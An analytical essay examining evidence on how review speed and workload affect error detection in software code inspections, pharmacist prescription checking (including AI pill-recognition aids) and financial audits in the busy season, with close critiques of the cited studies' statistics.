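Reviewing program code is closer to checking a spreadsheet than to proofreading. The compiler, which translates code into a form a machine can run, already rejects many typing errors. Most of the remaining errors are valid code that does the wrong thing, or missing code. To find them, a reviewer has to work out what each line does and compare it with what the program is supposed to do. This is slow, and software engineers have long had rules limiting how much a reviewer should read, usually to a few hundred lines an hour. The evidence for this limit comes from code written by people, mostly before 2010.

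### Fagan's inspections

The rules go back to 1976, when Fagan's *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* described a procedure in use at IBM. Four people, usually the program's designer, its coder, a tester, and a moderator from an unrelated project, first study the code separately. They then meet, and one of them paraphrases the code aloud, covering every branch at least once, while the others look for errors. The team records each error but doesn't discuss how to fix it. Afterwards the coder makes the corrections and the moderator checks them. If more than 5% of the material has changed, the team inspects all of it again.

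For operating systems and similar code, Fagan suggested 125 lines an hour for preparation and 150 for the meeting. At those speeds, 1,000 lines take each person nearly 15 hours, or about 59 hours for the whole team. The inspection rate is therefore 150 lines an hour counting only the meeting, 68 counting all of one person's time, and 17 counting everyone's. Writers who publish limits often don't make clear which rate they mean.

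Fagan also limited meetings to two hours, because most teams found fewer errors after that and recovered after a spell of different work.

The hourly figures were cautious starting points for scheduling, and each project was supposed to replace them with figures from its own records. IBM's *Inspections in Application Development* (1977) likewise told each site to adjust the time estimates to its own work. Fagan's paper also describes a much faster inspection that seems to have gone well. The insurer Aetna inspected the design and code of a 4,439-statement business program, covering the code at 709 statements an hour in preparation and 539 in the meeting. The two inspections found 82% of the errors that came to light by the end of six months' use. Business software was probably easier to read than an operating system, and the 82% leaves out errors that nobody noticed. Still, a limit of 500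 lines an hour would have ruled out the code inspection.

### The Cisco study

A study of 2,500 code reviews at Cisco gives more specific limits. It was published by Smart Bear, which sold the review software Cisco was using. Over ten months, 50 developers reviewed every change to a conferencing product before it went into the shared code. Smart Bear's own summary on AgileConnection, *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever*, advises reviewing at most 200 to 400 lines at a time, at most 300 to 500 lines an hour, and for at most 60 to 90 minutes.

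The session limit follows partly from the limits on size and speed, since reviewing 400 lines at 400 lines an hour takes an hour. Smart Bear also cites the general observation that concentration fades after 60 to 90 minutes. The size and speed limits come from plots of *defect density*, the number of defects found per 1,000 lines, which Smart Bear treats as a measure of the reviewer's effectiveness.

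*Smart Bear, Cisco, and the Largest Study on Code Review Ever*, Conley's critical reading of the full study, gives more of the numbers. The software's own defect records were unreliable, so Smart Bear picked 300 reviews at random and counted the defects mentioned in the discussions. The average was 32 defects per 1,000 lines. When reviewers read faster than 450 lines an hour, defect density was below average 87% of the time. This is weaker evidence against fast reading than it seems, because 61% of all the sampled reviews found no defects, so at least 61% were below average.

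Reviewers also found defects at a fairly steady rate of about 15 an hour. At that rate, a reviewer will record 50 defects per 1,000 lines when reading 300 lines an hour, 32 when reading 469, and 15 when reading 1,000. The reviewer would therefore fall below the Cisco average at about 450 lines an hour, where Smart Bear set its threshold, even if nothing in particular went wrong at that speed.

If all the code had contained the same number of defects per line, a steady number of finds per hour would mean that doubling the reading speed halved the share of defects found. The exponential search model predicts roughly this at high speeds. But nobody knew how many defects the Cisco code contained, and there are good reasons to think the number per line varied a lot.

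### The problem of dividing by lines

Suppose one reviewer spends half an hour on 100 difficult lines containing six defects and finds four. Another spends half an hour on the same 100 lines plus 300 lines of routine code that need only a glance, and finds the same four defects. Both have a detection rate of 67%. But the first reads 200 lines an hour and finds 40 defects per 1,000 lines, while the second reads 800 lines an hour and finds 10. On a plot like Smart Bear's, the second reviewer would look rushed and ineffective.

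This happens because the number of lines enters both measures. Extra lines raise the speed and lower the defect density, even if the review takes the same time and finds the same number of defects. If lines, minutes and defects varied independently between reviews, and by similar proportions, the logarithms of speed and defect density would still have a correlation of about −0.5.

Complicated code causes a second problem, because people read it more slowly and it probably contains more defects. Suppose complicated code has 50 defects per 1,000 lines and reviewers read it at 200 lines an hour, while simple code has 20 defects per 1,000 lines and they read it at 600. If they catch 60% of the defects in both, they will find 30 per 1,000 lines in the complicated code and 12 in the simple code. Slow reviews then look two and a half times as effective, although reviewers catch the same share of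 defects at both speeds.

Longer pieces of code do seem to have fewer problems per line. In *When Is It Cost Effective to Use Formal Software Inspections?* (2004), McCann plotted how often programmers had revised each class (a self-contained unit of code) in two Java programs. On average, a class four times as long as another had half as many revisions per line, or slightly fewer. Revisions are only a rough stand-in for defects, but the plots suggest that defects per line could fall as code gets longer even if every reviewer were equally careful.

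The Cisco study shows the same difficulty. In about 15% of reviews, the author had added explanatory notes for the reviewers, and these reviews found hardly any defects. Smart Bear concluded that authors had caught their own mistakes while writing the notes. Conley suspected that the notes had made reviewers less critical. Smart Bear read 300 of these reviews and saw reviewers arguing with the notes and raising other issues, which supports its conclusion. But it took a low defect density as a sign of clean code here and of poor reviewing elsewhere, and the density alone isn't enough to tell which is true.

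Different reviewers at Cisco sometimes spent very different amounts of time on the same code. Comparing what they found would have been better because it would have held the number of defects in the code constant, though not the reviewers' skill.

### Pages per hour at NASA

*An Analysis of Defect Densities Found During Software Inspections* (Kelly, Sherif and Hops, 1990) examined 203 inspections at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. Most were of documents and only 34 were of source code, so the inspectors counted pages instead of lines. Inspections that covered more pages found fewer defects per page. As at Cisco, both measures depend on the same quantity, here the number of pages. The mixture of documents may also have contributed to the result, because on the fitted curve a page of requirements yielded about six times as many defects as a page of code.

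NASA went on to set guidelines for the number of pages a team should cover in each hour of meeting. Shull and Seaman (2008), in *Interim Report on Heuristics about Inspection Parameters*, checked them against records from 2,529 inspections at five NASA centres, though not every record had the necessary data. The table shows the average number of defects found per inspection, with the number of inspections in brackets:

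| | Within the page-rate guideline | Outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1995 | 15.6 (115) | 7.4 (355) |
| 1995 onwards | 4.4 (23) | 4.1 (134) |

The difference was large before 1995 and negligible afterwards. Shull and Seaman had earlier reported that the guideline also held up in the newer data, but that effect disappeared when they corrected an error: some centres had entered the whole team's hours as the length of the meeting. Only 23 recent inspections were inside the guideline, so they could easily have missed a real benefit. They also found no obvious natural thresholds in plots of the data.

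Across both periods, teams that followed the guideline found more defects per page but fewer per hour of work. Either slower searching or using pages as the denominator would produce this pattern.

The evidence for the guideline on meeting length was weaker. Teams found an average of 23.6 defects in meetings of more than two hours, compared with 7.1 in shorter ones. Discussing and recording each defect takes time, so a team that finds many will finish late, and the difference is not a reason to hold longer meetings.

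Including the time spent writing up defects in the review rate can make slow reading look effective. Suppose a reviewer reads 100 lines in 20 minutes and then needs three minutes to write up each defect. If the reviewer finds two of the code's five defects, the review takes 26 minutes, a rate of 231 lines an hour. If the reviewer finds four, it takes 32 minutes, or 188 lines an hour. The more successful review appears slower, although the reading speed was the same.

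### A randomised experiment at Lucent

Researchers can avoid many of these problems by deciding at random how to run each inspection. Porter, Siy and colleagues (1997), in *An Experiment to Assess the Cost-Benefits of Code Inspections*, did this for 18 months at Lucent Technologies, where developers were writing a compiler with 55,000 new lines of code. For each of 88 inspections, the researchers randomly chose whether one, two or four people would review the code, and whether there would be one session or two. They drew the reviewers at random from a pool of 11 experienced developers.

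Four reviewers found no more defects than two, and splitting the same number of people between two sessions made no difference. Reviewers working alone did worse, so the researchers stopped using single reviewers after seven inspections. But team size no longer had a significant effect in a second analysis that accounted for the code and the people.

That analysis, by Porter, Siy and colleagues (1997), in *Understanding the Sources of Variation in Software Inspections*, looked for the reasons why some inspections found so many more defects than others. Their figures imply roughly this breakdown of the variation:

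| Source of variation in defects found | Share |
|---|---|
| Size of the code | 16% |
| Which part of the compiler it belonged to | 12% |
| Whether two particular reviewers took part | 18% |
| Team size, number of sessions, and repairs between sessions | 2% |
| Unexplained | 52% |

Different people wrote different parts of the compiler at different times, so the second row may partly reflect the programmers' skill or the stage of the project. Whether two particular reviewers were present mattered about as much as the size of the code. Researchers who compare slow reviews with fast ones without accounting for the reviewers and the code could easily mistake these differences for an effect of speed.

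Reviewers decided how long to prepare, so the experiment didn't test speed itself. They generally kept to the organisation's limit of 300 lines in at most two hours. Those who prepared for longer found slightly more defects, with a correlation of 0.26, or about 7% of the variation. Porter and colleagues left preparation time out of their model because longer preparation leads reviewers to find more defects, but finding defects also lengthens preparation. They warned that the same problem undermines advice to make reviewers spend a minimum amount of time.

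Porter and colleagues also could not calculate a detection rate. They tried to estimate the total number of defects from the overlap between reviewers. Two people who each independently find half of the defects should have about a third of their combined finds in common, but the typical overlap was zero. Each reviewer may have found only a small share of the defects, or the reviewers may have been good at finding different kinds. The lack of overlap could also be chance, since a typical inspection found only a handful of defects. The method didn't work for this data, so the researchers had to compare defects found per 1,000 lines instead. Random assignment makes that comparison much safer.

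Counting the issues reviewers raise would be even less reliable. At Lucent, only 18% of the issues recorded in meetings were true defects. Another 60% concerned readability or coding style, and 22% needed no change. Open-source projects don't record how many defects their reviewers find, so Rigby, German and colleagues had to use the number of issues discussed as a substitute in *Peer Review on Open-Source Software Projects* (2014).

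### Following the same programmers

Statistical adjustment can account for some of the differences between people when each person has reviewed several programs. The Personal Software Process is a training method in which developers write a series of programs and record their time and defects. They review their own work before compiling and testing it, and compiling and testing then reveal some of the defects the review missed.

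Kemerer and Paulk (2009), in *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, used two sets of this data, covering 371 and 246 programs, to study how review rate affects the share of defects removed. They controlled for other influences, partly with mixed models, which can give each programmer a separate baseline. This helps separate the effect of reading slowly from the effect of being a careful programmer. Paulk (2005), in *An Empirical Study of Process Discipline and Software Quality*, had already applied such methods to data from the same kind of training. Program size and programmer ability had significant effects on quality, but following recommended practice still helped after accounting for individual differences. Even people who reviewed their work consistently didn't always keep to the recommended speeds.

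This is better evidence for a speed limit than the plots from Cisco and NASA, but it still isn't an experiment on speed. The programmers chose how fast to read each program, and reviews that find more defects can still be slower because each defect takes time to deal with. The programmers were also checking their own course exercises, whose purpose they already understood. Even so, *Quality Is Free, Personal Reviews Improve Software Quality at No Cost* (2016) reports that, in data from these courses, design reviews caught only 53% of the defects introduced during design.

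### McCann's fitted line

McCann provides the only equation among these studies that directly links speed to a detection rate. For code inspections at Lockheed Martin, the fitted share of defects found was

E = 1 − 0.00075R,

where R is the number of lines covered per hour of preparation. Detection falls to one half at about 665 lines an hour and to zero at about 1,330.

R counts the preparation time of everyone on the team but not the meeting, so 665 lines per hour is not the half-detection rate for code. If four people prepare, a combined rate of 665 means that each of them skims the code at 2,660 lines an hour. They then find more defects in the meeting, which in McCann's data took about three times as much labour as the preparation. Counting both, the team finds half of the defects at about 166 lines per hour of labour, and including McCann's fixed overhead of two hours per inspection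 would lower that rate further.

The line probably also rests on very few inspections or groups of inspections. McCann's test of statistical significance uses a critical value for seven degrees of freedom, which implies a regression on eight or nine data points. The published figures are simulated, with the same characteristics as the company's confidential data. So few points can't settle the shape of the curve. The table compares McCann's line with an exponential search curve that has a ceiling of 100% and also passes through one half at 665:

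| Lines per hour of preparation | McCann's line | Exponential curve |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | 93% | 99% |
| 300 | 78% | 78% |
| 665 | 50% | 50% |
| 1,330 | 0% | 29% |

McCann gives 300 lines an hour as the typical rate for teams that weren't managing their speed, and the two curves agree at that rate. They disagree most at high speeds, where McCann accepts that a straight line is unsuitable. McCann's cost chart stops at 350 lines an hour, so the halfway point may be an extrapolation.

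The percentages also include only defects that someone eventually found. If a fifth of all defects were never found, an apparent detection rate of 50% would really be 40%, and the speed at which inspectors find half of the defects would drop from 665 to 500.

### How much of the rule to keep

Reading code faster very probably makes people miss more defects. The controlled experiments on oranges and castings found this effect in simpler searches, and code is unlikely to be exempt, since inspecting it takes more thought. The studies of code mostly agree, but they are weak evidence that speed causes the misses. A limit of a few hundred lines an hour is still a reasonable precaution, particularly against cursory reviews, because someone reading 1,000 lines an hour has only 3.6 seconds for each line.

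There is no good evidence that reviewers suddenly start missing most defects at 400 or 500 lines an hour, or that code reviewed more slowly has been checked adequately. The right speed depends heavily on the code. Fagan's paper gives inspection meeting rates of 150 lines an hour for operating systems and 539 for a business program. A company that applied one limit to both would waste time on the business program or rush the operating system.

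To find its half-detection rate, a company would have to run a timed experiment like the one on oranges, with errors seeded in its own code. The errors should be the kinds it most wants to catch, because a reviewer who spots a missing check in seconds may need an hour to notice that two parts of a program make incompatible assumptions.

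## Pharmacists verifying prescriptions

Pharmacists, like software engineers, mostly check work that a computer has already screened. They do two kinds of checking. Before anyone prepares a medicine, a pharmacist decides whether the order suits the patient. According to *Closed-Loop Medication Management with an Electronic Health Record System*, this means considering the patient's age, sex, weight, kidney function, allergies and other medicines, as well as the drug's dose, route, frequency and duration. Once the medicine is ready, a pharmacist compares the package and its label with the prescription. (In hospitals, nurses may double-check a dose again before giving it.)

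Ordering software warns about allergies and dangerous drug combinations, and barcode scanners catch many wrongly picked packages. *The road to safer dispensing* (Alivio, Teoh and Mukadam, 2025) describes a hospital in Perth, Australia, that introduced scanners in 2017. Wrongly picked medicines fell from 10.2% of recorded errors in an earlier audit to 3.8% in 2023. The most common error in 2023 was a label with the wrong instructions, which a person has to notice.

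Pharmacists catch about as large a share of errors as factory inspectors do. At one teaching hospital, observers found errors in 3.6% of 140,755 doses that technicians had filled, and the pharmacists' routine check caught 79% of the errors. *Incidence, type and causes of dispensing errors* (James, Barlow and colleagues, 2009), a review, gives an estimate of 85% for community pharmacies in England and Wales. Neither figure shows how detection changes with speed.

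### Prescriptions per hour

*Pharmacist workload and pharmacy characteristics* (Malone, Abarca, Skrepnek and colleagues, 2007) combined a survey of community pharmacies with insurance claims records. The pharmacies dispensed an average of 14.1 prescriptions per pharmacist hour. The risk of dispensing a potentially harmful combination of drugs was 3% higher for each extra prescription per hour.

If the increases compound, the risk is 19% higher at 20 prescriptions an hour than at 14.1, and 34% higher at 24. Pharmacists at the busier pharmacies may still catch most harmful combinations. Suppose the 85% detection rate for dispensing errors also applies to harmful combinations, so pharmacists miss 15% of them at 14.1 prescriptions an hour. A 34% increase would raise the miss rate to 20%.

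Extending the same curve further suggests that pharmacists would catch half of the harmful combinations at about 55 prescriptions an hour. But the curve can't hold at high speeds, because it predicts that they would miss every harmful combination at 78 an hour and more than 100% beyond that. The choice of formula also matters more as the speed rises. If each additional prescription per hour added 3% of the original risk, instead of compounding, the risk would be 30% higher at 24 an hour, close to the compounded figure. At 55 an hour, it would be 2.2 times the original instead of 3.3 times.

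Claims records show what a pharmacy dispensed, whether or not anyone noticed a problem. They don't show whether the pharmacist missed the interaction or knowingly accepted it, and Malone and colleagues didn't examine whether patients came to harm. Busy pharmacies may differ from quiet ones in their customers and equipment. For example, a pharmacy's level of automation also predicted how often it dispensed these combinations.

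Prescriptions per pharmacist hour understates how fast pharmacists verify prescriptions, because they also answer the phone, advise patients and give vaccinations. *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists' Reaction Time and Decision-Making* (Lester, Rowell and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that pharmacists spend 30 to 48% of their time verifying medicines. At 14.1 prescriptions an hour, that would be 77 to 123 seconds for each one.

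Suppose verification takes 40% of the time, or 102 seconds per prescription, and the other 153 seconds go to work that can't be hurried. At 20 prescriptions an hour, only 27 seconds would be left for verification, and between 23 and 24 an hour there would be none. The fixed time spent handling steel bars had the same effect. Real pharmacists can pass some of the other work to technicians or leave it undone, so their verification time probably falls less abruptly.

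This may help to explain why, according to Gianutsos (2025), in *Danger Behind the Counter?*, several studies found that errors increased significantly beyond 20 to 24 prescriptions an hour. The match with the example could also be a coincidence. Proposed legal and professional limits have been lower, at 10 an hour in Chicago and 15 in a recommendation from a US trade group. (Some employers set targets that push the other way.)

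Other studies have found no link between prescription volume and safety. A summary from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, *Mental demands of pediatric hospital pharmacy staff have varying effects*, suggests that limits on volume may not address the real problem if they don't account for how mentally demanding the work is. For example, ten repeat prescriptions for healthy adults may need less thought than one for a premature baby.

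### Errors per shift and errors per order

A study at a large hospital in Houston seems to show a much steeper effect. It covered 50 pharmacists, who verified 1,887,751 orders between July 2011 and June 2012, and 92 errors that staff reported. Pharmacy Times gives the rates in the first two columns below. The other two columns convert them to errors per 100,000 orders, using 150, 300 and 500 orders as typical of the three bands:

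| Orders per pharmacist per shift | Errors per 100 shifts | Errors per 100,000 orders, one pharmacist per shift | Errors per 100,000 orders, six pharmacists per shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100–200 | 2.58 | 17 | 2.9 |
| 201–400 | 8.44 | 28 | 4.7 |
| Over 400 | 11.11 | 22 | 3.7 |

Errors per shift more than quadrupled from the lowest band to the highest. But even if the risk per order stayed the same, a pharmacist who verifies 450 orders would make three times as many errors as one who verifies 150. We need errors per order to find out whether working faster makes each check less reliable.

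The obvious conversion in the third column can't be right, because it gives at least 17 errors per 100,000 orders in every band, while the rate for the whole study was 4.87. If each shift belonged to one pharmacist, there could have been at most about 3,570 shifts in the year, even at the lowest rate of 2.58 errors per 100 shifts. The average shift would then have included at least 529 orders, putting it in the highest band.

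The thesis behind the study, Gorbach's *Evaluating Risk Factors to Commit Medication Errors in Hospital Pharmacy Operations* (2013), suggests an explanation. It measured workload as the average number of orders per pharmacist on a shift and also recorded how many pharmacists were working, so a "shift" seems to mean the whole department's shift. The year had 1,098 day, evening and night shifts, with averages of 1,719 orders per shift and 8.4 errors per 100 shifts. That error rate is within the published range, and 1,719 orders would be a plausible load for about six pharmacists.

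Assuming six pharmacists on every shift, errors per order rise by about 60% from the lowest workload band to the middle one and then fall somewhat. But staffing probably varied. If the quietest shifts had only three pharmacists, their rate would be 5.7 errors per 100,000 orders, higher than in the middle band. The published rates therefore don't show whether a heavier workload made each check riskier. Gorbach found significant differences by workload, and also by time of day, type of day and number of pharmacists, but these are hard to separate with 92 errors.

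The low overall error rate is also doubtful. *Pharmacist intervention on prescribing errors* (Cabri et al., 2021) cites studies in which 8.8% to 14.7% of hospital orders contained a prescribing error. If Houston's orders were similar and its pharmacists caught 99% of the errors, they would still have missed 88 to 147 errors per 100,000 orders, 18 to 30 times as many as staff reported. Many prescribing errors are minor, and definitions vary, but under-reporting probably explains much of the difference.

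### Busy staff may record fewer errors

The National Academies' *Preventing Medication Errors* (2007) concludes that voluntary reports greatly underestimate medication errors, and lists time pressure among the reasons. Staff have less time to report errors when they are busy, and may also notice fewer of them. The share of errors reported may therefore fall in busy periods, which can make comparisons with quiet periods misleading.

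Suppose a pharmacy's staff make 100 errors in a quiet month. The pharmacist catches 80 of them at the final check and records half of those. In a busy month, the staff make 120 errors, and the pharmacist catches 70% of them and records 40% of those. Recorded errors fall from 40 to 34, while errors that reach patients rise from 20 to 36. A manager who relied on the records would conclude that the busy month was safer.

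Shao, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Workload of pharmacists and the performance of pharmacy services*, analysed monthly records from two large medical centres in Taiwan for 2012 to 2018. Pharmacists there averaged 52 prescriptions per working day and did all the dispensing themselves. Each extra prescription per pharmacist per day was associated with a 3.3% lower rate of recorded dispensing errors between 2012 and 2015, but a 0.9% higher rate between 2016 and 2018.

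Shao and colleagues think busy pharmacists reported errors less often in the earlier period because reporting was less convenient then, not because extra work made them more accurate. They think improvements to the hospitals' computer systems later made reporting easier. This is plausible, but they had no independent count of errors to test it against. The later increase was also barely significant, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.03% to 1.7%.

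The difference between the two hospitals is even harder to explain by workload. The first recorded about 13 dispensing errors per 10,000 prescriptions and the second about one, although their pharmacists handled almost the same number of prescriptions per day. Both hospitals used the same reporting system and marked pharmacists down for failing to report errors. A large difference in how fully pharmacists recorded errors seems more likely than a tenfold difference in accuracy, though those at the first hospital may have made more mistakes.

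Shao and colleagues also counted how often pharmacists suggested changes to prescriptions. In both periods, each extra prescription per day was associated with 2 to 3% fewer suggestions per 10,000 prescriptions. This fits the idea that hurried pharmacists review orders less thoroughly. It could also mean that they noticed just as many problems but didn't write up the minor ones, even though the hospitals paid them up to about $3.30 per suggestion.

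In Perth, staff recorded no errors at the final check among 3,383 items in March 2023 and 26 among 3,414 in October. Alivio and colleagues note that the two months with the most errors were busy, but staff recorded only one error in May, the busiest month, with 3,473 items. Such large swings at nearly constant volume probably reflect record-keeping more than accuracy, and Alivio and colleagues acknowledge that staff under-reported. The records also include only errors that someone caught, so a high count could reflect careful checking.

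### Tests with planted errors

Researchers can avoid the reporting problem by planting errors. Reilley, Grasha and Schafer (2002), in *Workload, Error Detection, and Experienced Stress in a Simulated Pharmacy Verification Task*, trained 102 young adults to check prescriptions in a realistic mock pharmacy. In two hours, some checked 72 orders, an average of 100 seconds each, and others checked 120, an average of 60 seconds each. Those with the heavier workload were modestly less accurate. Their ability to find errors also varied a lot, and they had particular trouble with data-entry mistakes.

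This experiment is better evidence that workload affects checking than any of the hospital records, because the experimenters set the number of orders. However, it tested only two speeds, and the participants weren't pharmacists. Participants given more orders didn't report significantly more stress or a heavier workload, so checkers may not notice when a faster pace makes them less accurate.

Family (2013), in *The effects of mental workload on medicines safety in a community pharmacy*, tested 104 qualified pharmacists and 93 students on real medicines. Each participant checked two sets of 25 items, with 25 minutes for each set. Some had to remember numbers as they worked, and others dealt with phone calls and visitors. The pharmacists in each group found 81 to 85% of the planted errors, and neither the memory task nor the distractions had a significant overall effect.

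The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Two thirds of pharmacists miss at least one of five dispensing errors* (2014) reports that interruptions cut accuracy from 90% to 70% in the same experiment. Those figures match the second set of items, but in the first set the interrupted pharmacists found 90% of the errors, while those who worked undisturbed found 80%. The headline is also less alarming than it sounds, because if pharmacists have an 83% chance of catching each error independently, about 60% of them will miss at least one out of five.

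In Family's experiment, the interrupted group got five extra minutes to make up for lost time. The experiment therefore tested whether interruptions disrupt concentration, but not the harm they do by using up checking time, which pharmacists at work don't get back. Flynn, Barker and colleagues (1999) observed dispensing in a working pharmacy and found errors in 6.55% of sets of prescriptions with a distraction and 5.64% of those without. Distractions had no significant effect on the set that staff were working on, but they did affect the number of errors over a half-hour. This could happen if staff rechecked the interrupted prescription and then hurried through the ones after it.

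Real pharmacies may handle clinical errors much worse than these experiments suggest. Gianutsos describes an investigation in which Chicago Tribune reporters presented pairs of prescriptions that could interact dangerously, and 52% of the pharmacies they tested failed to warn them. Some pharmacists may have noticed the interaction but said nothing. The reporters didn't record how busy each pharmacist was, so we can't tell how many of the failures were due to haste.

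### Checking photographs with AI advice

Some central pharmacies use robots to fill bottles and photograph the contents, so a pharmacist can compare pictures instead of handling pills. Lester and colleagues used photographs from one such mail-order pharmacy to test 30 pharmacists online. Each judged 100 images alone and 100 with advice from an AI system that identifies pills. About a quarter of the images showed the wrong medicine.

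Without AI help, the pharmacists rejected 81% of the wrong medicines and 5% of the correct ones. Half of them were then shown only the AI's verdict on whether the pill's features matched, and the other half were also shown its level of certainty. Counting both the cases the AI got right and those it got wrong, pharmacists shown only the verdict rejected about 91% of wrong medicines, and those also shown the certainty rejected about 95%. Only the group shown the certainty was usually faster than pharmacists working alone. The right kind of advice may therefore improve both speed and detection, as better lighting did for the castings. The comparison is not exact, because the images with and without AI help were different.

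Lester and colleagues say that showing the AI's uncertainty protected pharmacists when the AI wrongly approved a medicine. Pharmacists rejected 25 of 30 such medicines (83%) when they could see the uncertainty and 23 of 30 (77%) when they couldn't. But each pharmacist saw only two of these images, so the trial can't show whether either kind of advice makes pharmacists more or less likely to miss the AI's mistakes.

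Pharmacists typically took five to eight seconds per image, or up to about 700 images an hour. This is far faster than they dispense prescriptions, because comparing two photographs involves no phone calls, patient history or judgement about dose. An employer therefore couldn't use this rate to set a workload for the whole job.

The researchers chose images on which the AI was only 79% accurate, so that pharmacists would see enough of its mistakes. Its normal accuracy was 98.5%. Even at that level, if 1.5% of prescriptions contained the wrong medicine, the AI would give about one false warning for every genuine error, because correct prescriptions are so much more common.

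In *Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists' Trust in Automated Pill Recognition*, Kim, Rowell and colleagues (2026) asked 50 pharmacists to rate their trust in an AI after every image. When the AI wrongly rejected a medicine, trust fell, and it fell further if the warning came after the pharmacist had correctly accepted the medicine than if the AI's advice had been visible from the start. The analysis did not cover detection, so it doesn't show whether these pharmacists went on to ignore genuine warnings. In 93% of its mistakes, the AI had confused two pills of the same colour and shape, which a hurried pharmacist could easily confuse too.

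## Financial auditors in the busy season

Audit firms, like pharmacies, have busy and quiet periods, but theirs come at the same time every year. An auditor checks a company's annual accounts and gives investors an opinion on whether those accounts are reliable. *Auditors’ Responses to Workload Imbalance and the Impact on Audit Quality* (Heo, Kwon and Tan, 2021) reports that more than 65% of listed companies in the US, and over 90% in Korea and continental Europe, end their financial year in December. These companies' accounts all fall due within a few months, so auditors do much of their work between January and March, which they call the busy season.

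An audit is a kind of inspection. The auditor takes a sample of transactions, searches the records behind them for misstatements (wrong figures or statements), and decides whether each one matters. The auditor needs to catch only enough misstatements to tell whether the accounts as a whole would mislead an investor.

An auditor in a hurry can test fewer transactions or spend less time on each. Suppose 5% of a company's invoices are wrong, and an auditor tests 60 invoices and notices 80% of the errors in them. The chance of finding at least one error is 91%. Testing only 30 invoices lowers this to 71%. If the auditor tests all 60 but rushes and notices only half of the errors, the chance is 78%. Testing 30 invoices at that faster pace lowers it to 53%. Audits also involve estimates, such as how many customers will never pay, and these depend more on judgement than on searching.

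### Substitutes for a detection rate

Nobody outside the company and its auditor knows how many misstatements the draft accounts contained. The company normally corrects the ones the auditor finds before it publishes the accounts, and the rest stay hidden unless someone notices them later. Because researchers can't calculate a detection rate, they use other measures.

The most common measure of audit quality is *abnormal accruals*. Accruals are the part of a company's profit that it has recorded but not yet received or paid in cash, such as unpaid invoices. Researchers use similar companies to predict how large a company's accruals should be, and call the difference between the actual and predicted amounts abnormal. A large difference may mean that managers made overly aggressive estimates and the auditor accepted them, but it may also mean that the company had an unusual year.

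A *restatement*, in which a company corrects accounts it has already published, is a clearer sign that the auditor missed something. But restatements are rare and happen only if someone discovers the error.

The third measure comes from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), the US regulator that inspects audits. It records a *deficiency* when an auditor didn't gather enough evidence to support the audit opinion. This measures how thorough the audit was, but a thorough auditor can still miss errors. A deficiency also does not necessarily mean that the accounts are materially wrong, as the PCAOB (2026) notes in its report on the audit firm Deloitte.

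Abnormal accruals and restatements also depend on the company's own bookkeeping. If its accountants are careful, even a hurried auditor has little to miss.

### Audits at the peak

Accounts audited in the busy season look slightly worse on two measures of audit quality. López and Peters (2012), in *The Effect of Workload Compression on Audit Quality*, examined 8,384 sets of annual accounts from 2006 to 2009. Companies with December year-ends had larger abnormal accruals and were more likely to meet or beat certain earnings benchmarks, which can mean that managers adjusted the figures to reach them. Both patterns were stronger when more of an auditor's clients shared the same year-end, which researchers call *workload compression*.

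Heo and colleagues had more detailed data, because Korean law makes audit firms disclose the dates of their fieldwork and the hours each rank of auditor worked. They studied 1,016 audits for the 2014 financial year. A firm's busy season was the period when more than 20% of its clients had auditors at work on the same day, typically about three weeks in late January and early February. The table compares audits done mostly within that peak with the others:

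| | Peak | Off-peak |
|---|---|---|
| Number of audits | 671 | 345 |
| Days of fieldwork | 7.1 | 8.3 |
| Auditor hours after the year-end | 484 | 510 |
| Senior auditors' share of those hours | 305 | 329 |
| Accounts with a recorded misstatement | 14.8% | 10.1% |

After adjusting for differences between the companies, Heo and colleagues found that abnormal accruals were 16% larger at the peak and the odds of a misstatement were 19% higher. That increase in odds would raise the off-peak misstatement rate of 10.1% to about 11.8%, so the adjustment removed much of the raw gap.

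If the draft accounts were equally good in both groups, and people later discovered the same share of the errors that auditors missed, the auditors' miss rate rose by about 17%. An auditor who normally missed 20% of misstatements would then miss about 23% at the peak and still catch most of them.

The effect on misstatements disappeared when the researchers counted only corrections of material errors, the ones large enough to matter to investors. Busy auditors may let small errors through but still catch the large ones. But only 91 companies had corrected a material error, too few to rule out a modest effect.

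The comparison may also understate the harm. All 1,016 companies had December year-ends, so the off-peak audits mostly took place a few weeks before or after the peak, when the auditors were probably still busy.

### Long days and missing seniors

Busy-season audits took 15% fewer days than other audits but only 5% fewer hours, so these studies are better evidence on the effects of fatigue and stretched staffing than on the effects of inspection rate. Under the exponential search model, a checker who finds 80% of errors would still find 78% with 5% less time.

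Heo and colleagues estimate that senior auditors worked 12.4 hours per day of fieldwork on peak-season audits and 11.5 hours on off-peak audits, so long days were normal in both groups.

Senior auditors, who have more than three years' experience, accounted for most of the lost hours. Audit quality fell less when senior and junior auditors worked a larger share of the hours, but a larger share of partners' time made no such difference. Partners mostly review what the team has written down, so they can't easily spot a problem that nobody recorded.

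Auditors think long hours make their work worse. Persellin, Schmidt and colleagues (2018) surveyed 776 current and former auditors for *Auditor Perceptions of Audit Workloads, Audit Quality, and Job Satisfaction*. On average, respondents worked 65 hours a week in the busy season and 80 at its peak, and believed that quality began to fall beyond 60. They blamed deadlines and staff shortages, and described colleagues taking shortcuts and becoming less sceptical. These are opinions, and auditors who resent the long hours have a reason to think they do harm.

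A study of one large firm's internal records found that junior auditors' errors rose dramatically when they worked more than 55 hours a week (Florida State University, *Managing employee turnover, workload at auditing firms key to maintaining quality*, 2021). But most firms require at least 55 hours a week in the busy season, so longer weeks come mostly from the busiest part of the year, when deadlines are close and staff are working for several clients at once. The long hours, the deadlines or the number of clients could therefore cause the extra errors.

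Errors could plausibly rise suddenly, because auditors under enough pressure stop doing some of the checks. In the survey *Auditor time budget pressure* (1996), dysfunctional behaviour rose sharply as auditors came to see their time budgets as almost unattainable. A well-known example of such behaviour is signing off a test without doing it. Doing the other tests carefully doesn't make up for the skipped one, which the paperwork shows as complete.

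Researchers have set the time limit themselves in only a few studies. Heo and colleagues cite several experiments in which deadline pressure generally made auditors perform worse on tasks such as valuing inventory. *Time pressure, task complexity, and audit effectiveness*, a field experiment with 63 public accountants, found that time pressure and complexity interacted to make audits less effective, although neither the firms nor the auditors were a random sample.

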